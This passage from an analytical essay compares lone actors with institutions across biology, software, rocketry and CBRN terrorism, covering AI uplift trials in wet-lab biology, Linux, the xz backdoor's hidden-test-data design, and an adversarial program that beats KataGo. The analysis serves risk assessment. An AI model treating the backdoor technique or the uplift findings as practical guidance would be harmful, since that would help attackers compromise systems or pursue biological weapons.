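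However, the participants had advantages that an amateur at home would lack. Active Site supplied the laboratory, the materials and a stock list containing the right items, and it let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project on their own.

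An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more favourable result for AI, but with only ten people. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The task took three days, and participants received the necessary DNA. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time.

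Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so nobody relied entirely on the information on their screen. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group but describes only two, one at first and one later. In preparatory sessions, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

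The pilot showed that a complete beginner with the right DNA and some help can get bacteria to make proinsulin in three days. Open Insulin's volunteers have worked for years without getting from that step to a medicine.

### Why people do better on paper

AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI as with the internet alone, at about 17% compared with 5%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds.

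Experts working without AI answered four of the eight sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The novices scored 41% against the experts' 31% on questions about human pathogens and 28% against 22% on practical virology problems, but 25% against 33% on molecular biology. The comparison may not have been quite even, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues call "ample time".

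A test question already states the problem and the details that matter. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it in words the model can use, and judge whether the reply makes sense. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what hands should do. Lab work also has to succeed at every step, whereas test answers are marked separately. Even a correct plan still has to be carried out. In the American government's Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, young physicists produced a bomb design but did not build the bomb.

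In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best AI model working alone scored 49% on the molecular biology questions, which required no laboratory work. That was about twice what novices achieved with AI. Some of the gap between a model's test score and a novice's results therefore comes from novices not using the model well, and practice with chatbots might close that part without any laboratory practice.

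The models' own mistakes explain another part. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the DNA task in Active Site's trial. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method.

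Twelve people completed the task. They were 21% of the original 56, which suggests that most people with a sound plan failed through lack of skill, but 41% of the 29. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had started lab work with a plan that could not have worked. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that these 31 might have failed anyway. Still, people choose materials at a computer, and it is much easier to improve a model's advice than a stranger's lab skills.

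### Later models and better-prepared users

The evidence from 2025 suggests that the barrier remained. The models of that summer helped beginners make progress but did not measurably increase the number who finished. Most people who forecast the result had expected an increase. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, to predict the result of Active Site's trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how much they once had to learn, which would be natural if much of it was tacit.

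After seeing the result, the forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a 7% success rate with AI, rising to 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may now be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that a future trial could find a larger benefit, though better advice in a transcript doesn't show that participants could complete the experiment.

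British government tests from 2025 were already more favourable to AI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts models ahead of PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus. AISI also found that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". But nine of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks, more than half of them without AI, so AISI's finding is little evidence by itself of how much the AI contributed.

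Some critics object that beginners are the wrong people to test. Endo had graduate training and Ivins, if he was the sender, had decades of experience. Someone who already knows the basics may lack only one or two skills, and can tell when a model's answer makes no sense. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions. If so, AI would help trained people do dangerous things before it helped beginners, and a trial on beginners would detect the danger late.

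The usual reply is that beginners far outnumber experts, which matters only if beginners have some real chance of success. If one American in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, that would be about 340 people, but at the same rate only 0.2 would be expected among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. This calculation assumes that trained people are no likelier than anyone else to want to kill on that scale. It also leaves out the large group in between, people with a biology degree and a few months of lab work, whom neither Active Site nor Los Alamos tested.

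A researcher on the Active Site trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees that researchers should start designing studies of experts now. Such studies are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. The researcher also warns that trials may understate what people could do with a model after months of practice or with software built around it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and AI companies released several new models while it was under way.

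Automation could reduce the need for bench skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the machines, so the person making the request needs little bench skill. But its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells, and people built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked the supplies and fixed some of the faults. An outsider with access to such a laboratory would still depend on its staff's tacit knowledge, and the staff could refuse the order.

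## Open-source software: from one founder to paid contributors

Software suits individuals better than rocketry or biology does. A programmer who makes a mistake often finds out within seconds and can try again for free. Copying software costs almost nothing, which is how PGP spread abroad quickly. A large program also divides into parts, so someone can make a new webcam work with an operating system without knowing how that system manages memory.

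Open-source software adds a further advantage, because newcomers can start from working code and strangers can send back improvements. Developers publish the source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A hobbyist started Linux, the most famous example, but by the time it had clearly won, most of the people writing it were doing so for an employer. This weakens the common claim that Linux proves a hobbyist can beat the largest companies in the world.

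### Linux and what it started from

In August 1991 Linus Torvalds, a 21-year-old student at the University of Helsinki, told an internet newsgroup that he was writing a free operating system as "just a hobby". He had written a kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's processor, memory and devices among other programs. The first public version, released that September, had about 10,000 lines of code.

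A kernel is of little use by itself, but the GNU project had already written much of the rest of an operating system. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, had announced GNU in 1983 as a free replacement for Unix, which Bell Labs engineers created around 1970. By 1991 GNU had a compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, as well as a shell for typing commands and many small utilities. Torvalds compiled his kernel with GNU's compiler and ran GNU's shell on it. In 1992 he adopted GNU's licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code.

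GNU still lacked a kernel that worked, although the Free Software Foundation, the non-profit behind it, had started one in 1990. Torvalds beat this small institution to a working kernel, but he was years behind commercial Unix, which companies were already selling for PCs like his. Textbooks explained how Unix worked, so he knew what he was aiming for.

Within months, other programmers began sending Torvalds changes. Brown (2026) argues in *Zack's Kernel News* that nobody before Torvalds really understood how to run an open-source project, and that the leaders of GNU's projects were isolated and generally unwelcoming. That is probably too harsh on everyone else, but Torvalds did release new versions often and accept help from people he had never met. His job gradually changed from writing code to deciding whose code to accept, and then to choosing the people who made those decisions. By 2016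 he was personally signing off on only 0.2% of changes, according to *Linux at 25* (Ramel, 2016).

Linux overtook commercial Unix at different times in different markets. It first appeared on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 1998. It took a permanent lead in 2004 and ran all 500 machines in November 2017, according to Slashdot's *All 500 of the World's Top 500 Supercomputers Are Running Linux* (2017). Unix had once held 96% of the list, according to Hemsoth's *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run* (2013). Among ordinary servers, Linux was ahead of Unix by early 2012, with 20.7% of revenue to Unix's 18.3%, according to Internet News' *Linux Server Revenues Growing Faster Than Windows, Hit $2.4 Billion in 1Q12* (2012). Windows still took half of the revenue. Unix servers cost far more each, so Linux had probably passed Unix in the number of machines some time earlier.

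Linux prevailed over Unix partly because every Unix vendor had its own version, tied to its own processors, as TechCentral.ie's *Linux dominates supercomputing* (2017) explains. A company could adapt Linux to cheap processors without asking a competitor's permission. Linux now runs on 4 billion Android devices and more than 200 million servers, according to the Linux Foundation's *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux* (2026).

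### Who writes Linux now

The editors of LWN, a news site about Linux, began matching kernel changes to contributors' employers in 2007. Lindahl (2007), in *Companies contributing to the Linux kernel*, says they were responding to a *Time* article that credited Linux to volunteers. Lindahl reproduces their figures, and Practical Technology gives figures from a report published the following year. Corbet (2026) gives the most recent figures in *Development statistics for 6.19* and *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*.

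| Period or release | Known employer or consultant | No employer | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to early 2007 | 61% | 9.6% | 29.5% |
| 2008 report | 74% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| 2016 report | about 85% | 7.7% | about 7% |
| Linux 6.19, February 2026 | 86% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Linux 7.0, April 2026 | 84% | 4.2% | 11.7% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the 2007 figures seem to count lines of code rather than separate changes, and Practical Technology presents the 2008 figures as shares of developers. But the shift toward paid contributors is clear. Paid contributors made 84% of the changes in Linux 7.0 if everyone in the unknown group was a volunteer, and 96% if they all had employers.

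Linux stopped being one person's project within months of its release, and by 2006 at the latest it was no longer mainly an amateur project. That second change probably came several years earlier, since IBM had promised to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, but nobody has comparable figures from before 2005.

Volunteers may have moved into paid work rather than lost interest. The 2016 report, which Ramel quotes, suggests that anyone who can get code accepted soon receives job offers, so "volunteer developers tend not to stay that way for long". More than half of new developers were already paid when they sent in their first change. Companies were hiring the good amateurs, much as armies had hired the rocket builders, but the programmers they hired could keep working on the same project in public.

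Employees also make most of the decisions about which changes to accept. Linux maintainers add a sign-off when they accept somebody else's change, and in Linux 6.19 people with no employer gave only 1.6% of these sign-offs. Staff at Meta gave 11.8% and staff at Google gave 9.9%.

AI may be bringing more outsiders back. Linux 7.0 included work by 489 first-time contributors, up from the usual fewer than 300, and Corbet guesses that many of them used language models to find bugs and write fixes. Linux 7.3, released in October 2026, had 807 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, thought that between a third and a half of the 648 networking changes queued for that release were minor AI-driven fixes and cleanups. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," he wrote. Outsiders can now find and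 fix small faults much more easily, but a maintainer, usually a paid one, still has to check their work. Many newcomers also leave quickly. Of the 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022, 36% contributed to only one release, and about 20% were still active in 2025.

### Fabrice Bellard

The work of Fabrice Bellard, a French programmer, is harder to attribute to a crowd of contributors or to paid staff. In 2000 he started FFmpeg, which plays and converts almost every common audio and video format and is now part of many video players and websites. In 2003 he released QEMU, which imitates one kind of computer on another, so that a PC can run software written for a phone's processor. QEMU translates the software's instructions in blocks and saves each translation for reuse, which is much faster than interpreting every instruction each time it runs. Security researchers use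 QEMU to examine malicious programs safely, and attackers can use it to look for flaws.

Bellard wrote the first versions of both programs largely by himself, and whole industries came to rely on them. He did not outpace companies with either one. Companies had designed most of the formats that FFmpeg handled, and VMware was selling software for running one computer inside another by 1999. Other people have since done most of the work on both programs, so even Bellard's projects moved from a single founder to a community.

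Bellard's record for calculating pi is a clearer win. In August 2009, Daisuke Takahashi of the University of Tsukuba calculated about 2.577 trillion digits on a Japanese supercomputer. On 31 December, Bellard announced almost 2.7 trillion. In *Pi Computation Record*, Bellard (2009) says he did most of the work on one desktop computer costing less than €2,000, and that every record since 1995 had needed a supercomputer costing millions.

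| | Takahashi | Bellard |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.577 trillion | 2.700 trillion |
| Machine | Supercomputer | Desktop PC |
| Time | 29 hours | 131 days |
| Relative speed of machine | 2,000 | 1 |

*French engineer claims new Pi record* (Dawn, 2010) reports that the main calculation took 103 of the 131 days, and that most of the rest went to checking the answer and converting it from binary to decimal. Bellard's computer ran for about 108 times as long as the supercomputer but was 2,000 times slower, so on paper he used about an eighteenth of the computing. This is only a rough measure of his program's efficiency, because the answer alone filled 1,137 gigabytes, and much of the time in a calculation this large goes to moving numbers between disk and memory, where a supercomputer's advantage may be smaller.

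He wrote the software himself, using a formula that David and Gregory Chudnovsky had published in the 1980s. It is less certain that he was an amateur. *Pi calculation smashes records* (Edwards, 2010) places him at a Paris engineering school, while Dawn describes him only as a software engineer. The equipment cost so little that he could easily have managed without an employer's help.

Bellard meets the definition of outpacing because he beat every institution in the world at one task. He had few rivals, though, and he beat the old record by less than 5%. A university with a supercomputer could have gone further if it had been willing to book more time. He could compete because the task had no deadline, so he could make up for slow hardware with a better program and four months of waiting. His success wasn't a fluke. The record lasted until August 2010, when Alexander Yee, an American student,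 and Shigeru Kondo, a Japanese engineer, reached 5 trillion digits on a desktop that Kondo had built (Freiberger, 2010, *Computer geeks break Pi record*).

### ArduPilot and the attack on Russia's bombers

Unlike pi, an autopilot has a military use. ArduPilot is open-source software that reads a drone's motion sensors and satellite position, adjusts its motors many times a second and flies it along a chosen route. Hobbyists began writing it in the late 2000s for Arduinos, cheap circuit boards popular with students and tinkerers.

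On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine used small drones to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* says the attack used more than 100 drones, which agents had smuggled into the country. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five targeted bases, one of which was not hit because the munitions exploded on the way. Footage the Ukrainians released showed ArduPilot in use. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that ArduPilot navigated the drones and let them continue along their paths by themselves.

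404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* says that the attack destroyed a third of Russia's long-range bombers. That is close to Ukraine's claim, but American officials estimated that the attack destroyed only about ten aircraft, which would still be a remarkable result for such cheap weapons.

Jason Short, one of ArduPilot's creators, had not expected Ukraine to use the software in drone strikes on bombers. "I just wanted to make flying robots," he wrote in a post quoted in *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes*. He and the other hobbyists had made one part of the weapon. The state supplied the explosives, agents, lorries, pilots, secrecy, and intelligence on the bombers' locations and weak points. The planning took 18 months, according to OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025).

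The military capability belonged to the state. Without the security service, the hobbyists would have had a drone that could fly to a set of coordinates, but no way of getting it within range of a bomber in Siberia. Ukraine could have replaced ArduPilot with another autopilot after some delay.

The hobbyists' contribution still matters because they turned something that armed forces had once paid a lot for into a free download. Ukraine, the weaker side in its war, gained more from this than Russia lost by it that day. A small group attacking a less protected target would need much less than Ukraine did. In 2018, attackers exploded two commercial drones near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a parade in Caracas, injuring several soldiers but missing him.

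### The xz backdoor

Ukraine borrowed software from hobbyists, while in the xz case somebody tried to use a hobbyist's software to break into institutions' computers. The xz program compresses files and comes with most versions of Linux. For years an unpaid Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone.

In late 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin improvements to xz. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that he had been struggling with his mental health. Jia Tan gradually became a maintainer, with the power to release new versions.

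Two releases of xz in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way in. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads part of xz, and the backdoor would have let its owner run commands on those systems without a password. The intruder used public-key cryptography so that only the holder of a particular private key could use the backdoor. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in compressed files disguised as test data. The step that activated it was in the files people downloaded but not in the public source code, so reading that source code revealed nothing wrong.

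Andres Freund found the backdoor before it reached most of the Linux versions that companies rely on. He worked on the PostgreSQL database for Microsoft and was not a security analyst. While measuring the database's performance, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) says he first suspected that only Debian, one version of Linux, had been compromised.

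Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The years of patient work, the supporting accounts and the quality of the code suggest an organised group, perhaps working for a state. But a single determined person could also have done it, and would then have come close to one of the largest narrow wins in the history of hacking.

Freund's discovery is easier to classify. He was a paid professional investigating something nobody had assigned to him, and his job at Microsoft gave him the time and skill to look into a half-second delay. Because the code was open source, he could trace the fault into someone else's program. But the first malicious release had been public for about five weeks by then, and a slightly faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed much longer. Large companies had been depending on xz without paying for its maintenance, which left one tired volunteer to judge whether a helpful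 stranger was honest.

### Leela Zero and KataGo

Outsiders have also reproduced a famous result in AI. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI company, published a paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Later that year DeepMind described AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess.

The method is a loop. A neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses those suggestions to explore possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network did alone. After many games, the network trains on the search's choices and the results, and the improved network plays the next games. DeepMind's papers gave outsiders the network's design, the search method, the training procedure and many of the settings. They also showed that learning from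 nothing could work, which had been the greatest uncertainty.

Outsiders lacked the computing power to repeat DeepMind's training. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had written Go and chess programs, estimated that it would take about 1,700 years on an ordinary computer. Within weeks of the October paper, he launched Leela Zero, which divided the work among volunteers who ran games on their own machines and paid for the electricity.

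Leela Zero became very strong within months, but an institution reached the top level first. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of DeepMind's work, which won all 20 games against four leading professionals and about 98% of its games against that spring's Leela Zero. The volunteers kept working on Leela Zero, and it improved greatly over the next year or so, partly with the help of what Facebook had published. They were therefore roughly one to two years behind DeepMind, though nobody can measure the lag exactly because DeepMind never released its program for others to play.

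KataGo was much more efficient. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compares the computing that each project used, partly in graphics processors (GPUs) and partly in Google's own AI chips (TPUs):

| Program | Who ran it | Main training run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | DeepMind | 5,000 TPUs for several days | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | about 74 GPU-years |
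| Leela Zero | Volunteers | Home computers over several years | at least 10 times KataGo's |
| KataGo | David Wu | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo passed ELF's final strength with about a fiftieth of the computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, a typical rental price at the time, ELF's run would have cost about $1.9 million and KataGo's about $37,000.

Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. AlphaZero's network learned who won, a single fact about a game that may last hundreds of moves. Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board, so it could learn where a game had gone wrong. KataGo also searched deeply on only a quarter of the moves. At the start of training, it explored up to 600 continuations on those moves and 100 on the others, an average of 225, so it could play about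 2.7 times as many games with the same computing as it could by exploring 600 every time.

Wu took the basic method from DeepMind. He also borrowed the practice of starting with a small network and enlarging it, which Leela Zero had used, and the idea of predicting the opponent's reply, which came from an earlier Facebook program. He is the paper's only author and worked outside the AI industry, but he was not a lone amateur, because his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, provided the computing for KataGo's early runs. Since late 2020, volunteers have trained KataGo on their own machines, and anyone can download the trained networks, as with open-weight language models.

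KataGo also had a weakness that could be exploited. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program of its day and describes how researchers trained another program specifically to beat it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a good amateur player, learned its method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that would have easily beaten him in a normal game.

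The reductions in computing may not carry over fully to other problems. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest practical precedent but cautions that the best way to divide the computing depends on the game. Large amounts of computing also remained useful despite the greater efficiency. KataGo's later, stronger networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days by 2022, about 29 times as much as the run that beat Facebook's program.

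## How often individuals matched institutions

The Wright brothers, Linus Torvalds and Fabrice Bellard are famous because they succeeded. Their stories are poor evidence of how often outsiders succeed, because hardly anybody writes about the people who tried the same thing and failed.

### How a tiny success rate produces famous winners

Selection bias is the error of judging how often something succeeds from a list made up mostly of remembered successes. The error can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 hobbyists and 50 institutional teams all try to improve on the best existing device of some kind. Each hobbyist has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and each team a 1 in 5 chance.

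1. On average, 5 hobbyists succeed (100,000 ÷ 20,000).
2. On average, 10 teams succeed (50 ÷ 5).
3. A complete history would therefore credit hobbyists with 5 of the 15 successes, or a third.
4. Journalists like underdogs. If they write about all five hobbyists but only three of the teams, hobbyists account for 5 of the 8 famous successes, or 63%.

Each team was 4,000 times as likely to succeed as each hobbyist, and 99,995 hobbyists failed. Someone who read only those eight stories might conclude that hobbyists usually beat institutions.

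A low success rate isn't always reassuring, though. If the attempts are independent, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one hobbyist succeeds. Someone who fears that any hobbyist at all will succeed should care about that figure, rather than the 1 in 20,000 that matters to an investor choosing a hobbyist to back.

The chance that at least one amateur succeeds depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. If everyone faces the same obstacle, such as the price of an orbital rocket, another 100,000 hobbyists who cannot pay it do not raise that chance.

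### Inventions and patents

The economists John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman made the best-known attempt at a systematic count, studying the origins of about sixty important twentieth-century inventions. Individuals produced more than half of them, according to Jewkes's summary in *The Sources of Invention* (1958), reprinted by FEE, an American free-market foundation. Several of these inventions had military uses, including the jet engine, the helicopter and the gyrocompass. Others did not, such as the zip fastener and Kodachrome colour film, which began with two musicians.

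They defined an individual loosely, including people working on their own behalf, often with little money, but also employees of universities and similar places who could choose their own research. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, which gives the exact total as 61, lists penicillin and the cyclotron (a particle accelerator) among the individual inventions, although both came from paid professionals in university laboratories rather than lone amateurs.

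The study also covered only invention, not development, and it left out atomic energy and satellites. An inventor counted as an individual even if a company then spent far more on turning the idea into a product. Jewkes described how schoolteachers and young amateurs worked out the basis of rocketry before the German army built the V-2. Counting only inventions would credit the amateurs and leave out the army's work on the missile.

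"More than half" is a share of successes, like the hobbyists' third in the hypothetical example, so interpreting it requires knowing how much inventing individuals did. Hintz's *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D* finds that individuals received more American patents than companies did until the early 1930s, and nearly half of all patents through the 1950s. If individuals produced about half of all patented inventions and a little over half of the important ones, their successes were about in proportion to their output. The comparison is rough because Jewkes and his colleagues counted some university staff as individuals and included inventions from several countries.

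Independent invention was already becoming harder. *The Decline of the Independent Inventor* follows highly productive American inventors of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They became increasingly likely to form long-term ties with companies, partly because inventing required more and more money and training. In the Northeast they tended to take jobs at large firms, while in the Midwest they more often ran firms that carried their own names. The rocket builders of the 1930s were following a path that many other inventors had already taken.

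Patents allow a better test than a list of great inventions, because they also include unimportant inventions, which are the majority. In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming (2010) analysed more than half a million patented inventions, using later citations to judge their importance. Lone inventors had more failures and fewer breakthroughs than teams, contrary to the popular view that they have more of both. Those who also belonged to no organisation did especially badly.

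Singh and Fleming argue that colleagues help by rejecting bad ideas early and supplying knowledge to combine in new ways. A team's range of technical experience did more to prevent poor inventions than to produce breakthroughs, while outside contacts were relatively more useful for breakthroughs. Phil Zimmermann's home-made cipher for PGP fits this account because he released it before a skilled critic had seen it.

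But the disadvantage of working alone depends on the invention. Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2020), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, used American patents from 1985 to 2009 (more than a million, according to Goizueta Business School's *Innovation*). They defined a breakthrough as an invention in the top 5% of its product class by citations, which is far more ordinary than the first aeroplane.

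People working alone were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough in utility patents, which cover how something works, but were at no disadvantage in design patents, which cover how something looks. Chan, Mihm and Sosa suspected that this was because a design is hard to divide. Several engineers can work separately on the parts of a personal computer, but several people designing one logo spend much of their time coordinating. They tested the idea only on utility patents and found that lone inventors did relatively better when an invention was hard to split into parts. Lone inventors who had collaborated with others before could outperform teams on such inventions.

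This fits several cases in dual-use technology. Agreeing on a secret over an open line took little more than a single idea, and Ralph Merkle found a way to do it on his own. Different people can design an orbital rocket's engines, tanks and guidance, which favours whoever can hire more people. The work on Linux also divides easily, but Torvalds could benefit from that only because strangers volunteered to help.

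Patents are still a poor guide to dual-use technology. They miss hackers' break-ins, the encryption methods GCHQ kept secret, and Linux, which Torvalds gave away. Citations measure an invention's influence on later patents, which may have little to do with its military value. The only inventor named on a patent may be a company employee with a well-equipped laboratory. An inventor can also patent a machine without having the money to build it at a useful size. People who gave up before filing do not appear in the data, so patent studies reduce selection bias but do not remove it.

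### People who sought chemical and biological weapons

Counts of people who tried to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons are more directly relevant, and they include some failed plots. Most of the recent counts come from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) counts perpetrators, treating an organisation as one perpetrator. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* counts events between 1990 and 2011. *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) has newer counts of events and of the people involved.

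| Unit counted | Total | Share acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Well-documented chemical or biological perpetrators | 163 | 57% |
| CBRN events, 1990–2011 | 458 | 14%, including small cells |
| CBRN events, 1990–2024 | 593 | 14.2%, plus 7.8% for small cells |
| Identified people, 1932–2024 | 541 | 34% |
| Criminal CBRN events, mostly 2014–2023 | 71 | 87.3% |

The share acting alone ranges from about a seventh to almost nine tenths, mainly because some researchers counted perpetrators and others counted events. A group that carries out 20 attacks is one perpetrator but 20 events. The two large counts of events also mostly leave out ordinary crime, and most people who act alone have criminal motives rather than a cause. Binder lists 184 people who acted alone, of whom 136 had criminal motives.

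Individuals seem to carry out their plans about as often as organisations do. In the 1990–2011 data, 51% of events involving individuals or small cells became attacks, compared with 42% of those involving formal terrorist organisations. If individuals and cells accounted for 14% of the 458 events, they were involved in only about 64, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) found that the individuals' plots were cruder and smaller, and that individuals largely matched their ambitions to their abilities. A person who attempts something easy will often succeed. Individuals' failures may also be harder to find, because when someone tells nobody about a plan and then drops it, there is no informer or trial.

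Biological weapons were much harder than chemical ones. Ackerman and colleagues found that 69% of the perpetrators who pursued chemical weapons used one, compared with 25% of those who pursued biological weapons. These figures include organisations, and "use" meant only that the perpetrator released the agent with some measurable effect. Ackerman and colleagues warn that attacks are more likely than abandoned plots to reach the public record, so the true success rates are probably lower.

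Binder found only 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves had abandoned, and 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. Binder thinks many other conventional attackers may have considered CBRN weapons first, though nobody has shown this.

Twelve of the 184 individuals caused at least five deaths each, and 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. This is serious harm, but it isn't evidence that individuals can match states. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale by 1915, and Binder concludes that violent groups and individuals outside governments generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. The few sophisticated biological cases involved criminals with inside access. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack or attempt in Binder's main database has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from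 person to person.

An older survey reached a similar conclusion about biology. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, looked for every publicly reported case of the twentieth century, including threats and hoaxes. In a revised version published in February 2001, Carus could confirm 27 of 54 alleged terrorist cases and 56 of 82 criminal cases. Some of the people involved wanted to kill on a large scale but lacked the ability. The revision predates the anthrax letters, whose sender was an insider if the FBI was right.

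### Scoring the known cases

The table below sorts 31 cases from aviation, cryptography, hacking, rocketry, biology and software by the five outcomes: outpacing institutions, being first in public, matching institutions at the same time, matching them after a lag, and winning narrowly. It leaves out cases where an institution did most of the work, such as SpaceX and the university rocket teams, and cases like the xz backdoor where nobody knows how many people were involved. One case represents each group of nearly identical ones. "Capital" includes computing power. The last column names the main obstacle, which is often debatable.

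| Case | How lone | Outcome | Lead or lag | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers, 1903 | Small team | Outpaced | Led their army by over 5 years | Capital, later on |
| Robert Goddard, 1926 | Paid professional | Outpaced | Led states by over 7 years | Capital |
| Berlin rocket club, about 1932 | Volunteers | Outpaced | Led armies briefly | Capital |
| Diffie and Hellman, digital signatures, 1976 | Paid professionals | Outpaced, as far as anyone knows | Unknown | Ideas |
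| Fabrice Bellard, digits of pi, 2009 | One person | Outpaced | Led by at least 7 months | Capital |
| Yee and Kondo, digits of pi, 2010 | Small team | Outpaced | Led, for an uncertain time | Capital |
| Diffie and Hellman, public-key encryption, 1976 | Paid professionals | First in public | About 6 years behind | Ideas |
| Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Paid professionals | First in public | About 3.5 years behind | Ideas |
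| Biham and Shamir, differential cryptanalysis, about 1990 | Paid professionals | First in public | About 16 years behind | Ideas |
| Ralph Merkle, 1974 | One person | Matched after a lag | About 4 years | Ideas |
| Phil Zimmermann, PGP, 1991 | One person, with advice | Matched after a lag | About 14 years after RSA | Skill |
| Linus Torvalds, first Linux kernel, 1991 | One person | Matched after a lag | About 20 years after Unix | Labour |
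| Kip Daugirdas, MESOS rocket, 2022 | One person, with helpers | Matched after a lag | About 80 years | Capital |
| OSCAR 1 satellite, 1961 | Small team | Matched after a lag | About 4 years | Capital |
| GoFast rocket, 2004 | Small team | Matched after a lag | About 60 years | Capital |
| Meraki II rocket, 2025 | Small team | Matched after a lag | About 81 years | Capital |
| ArduPilot | Volunteer network | Matched after a lag | Not measured | Materials |
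| Leela Zero | Volunteer network | Matched after a lag | 1 to 2 years | Capital |
| Joe Engressia, telephone whistling | One person | Narrow win | – | Skill |
| José Luis Delgado, attack on MQOM, 2026 | One person | Narrow win | – | Ideas |
| Hacker with AI agents, September 2026 | One person | Narrow win | – | Skill |
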